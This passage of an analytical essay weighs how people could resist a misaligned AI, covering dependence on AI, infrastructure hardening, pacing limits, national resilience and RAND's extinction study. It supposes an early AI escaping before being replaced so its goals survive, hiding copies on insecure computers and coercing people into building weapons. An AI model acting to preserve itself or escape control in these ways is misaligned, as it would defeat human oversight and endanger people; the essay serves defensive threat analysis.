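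Meanwhile, people are coming to depend on AI, which makes resistance more expensive. Near-daily use has more than doubled in Epoch AI's data. Suppose switching off all advanced AI would cost a country 2 per cent of its income this year but 20 per cent in ten years, when staff at hospitals and power companies have forgotten how to work without it. If the country's stake stays the same, its staying power falls by nine tenths.

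Waiting could be risky for the AI as well. Companies replace their models often, and the next one might not share the old one's goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an early misaligned AI would have to solve alignment in secret to make sure its successors shared its goals. If it couldn't, it might decide to escape while it was still fairly weak. Goldstein's argument that a side should fight before the balance shifts against it would then apply to the AI as much as to people. People might face a clumsy early attack, which is the kind they have the best chance of surviving.

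### What people could gain by waiting

People could use the same years to make their systems harder to attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so defenders can try to build protections that cleverness alone can't get around. If a water pump starts only when a person turns a wheel, no hacker can start it, however intelligent, though the person might still do what an AI told them.

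*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to RAND's work on such safeguards, is less confident that they would hold but notes that they would be very valuable. The safeguards would also protect people from criminals, hostile governments and companies trying to seize power with an obedient AI. People who don't believe in rogue AI would therefore still benefit, which is a good reason to start now.

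Better AI helps defenders find weak points in their software, but repairs take time to reach users. In one of Epoch AI's tests, an AI model that anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had written but not yet delivered to users. Defenders who used AI to find flaws but took a month to install the repairs might therefore help an attacker. To avoid this, they would have to install repairs faster, and the longest delay often comes from organisations' reluctance to restart their computers.

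People could also try to slow AI down until they understand it better. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross one until they can better understand and monitor their models. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or spend the pause finding better ways to train. The delay would be useful only if detection improved during it.

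Several RAND researchers want governments to prepare for trouble however AI develops. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it.

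Resilience would make extreme measures, such as disconnecting the internet, less harmful. If an unprepared country loses 10 units a day without the internet and can bear a total loss of 100, it has to reconnect after ten days. If local radio, paper records and power stations that can run on their own cut the loss to 2 units a day, it can hold out for fifty. The extra forty days might be enough to find most of the AI's copies, and an AI that knew about these preparations would have less reason to think people would give in.

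### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Vermeer is more hopeful about humanity's survival than about his three emergency measures. In 2025 he, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published a RAND study, which he described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They found that an AI could wipe out humanity, but only with extreme difficulty. Nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to kill everyone, and pandemics are a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. People live in too many places for any one disaster to reach them all easily. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people.

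That is an advantage in a long war and makes a sudden, complete defeat less likely. But the Existential Risk Observatory replied, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that an AI in control of the world would be in no hurry. It could force some people to kill others, or trick a few into making weapons, and try again after every failure. The reply seems right about an AI that has already won. Before then, the difficulty of killing everyone protects people, because a failed attempt would alert the survivors while they still had factories and armies.

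The study is good evidence that humanity could survive a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that it could keep fighting through one. Eight hundred thousand people scattered around the world couldn't run a chip factory or a modern power grid, and might be unable to threaten an AI for centuries.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. That would give people time to find and fix problems. They prefer resilience to keeping AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because one flaw in a model that everyone relied on could cause failures everywhere at once. This is a strong argument against depending on one supposedly safe AI, since it is harder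 to corrupt many different systems.

The argument about slow adoption works much better for ordinary accidents than for a hostile AI. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI will probably be just as slow to replace its insecure computers, and an AI looking for somewhere to hide could use those computers before the hospital adopts AI.
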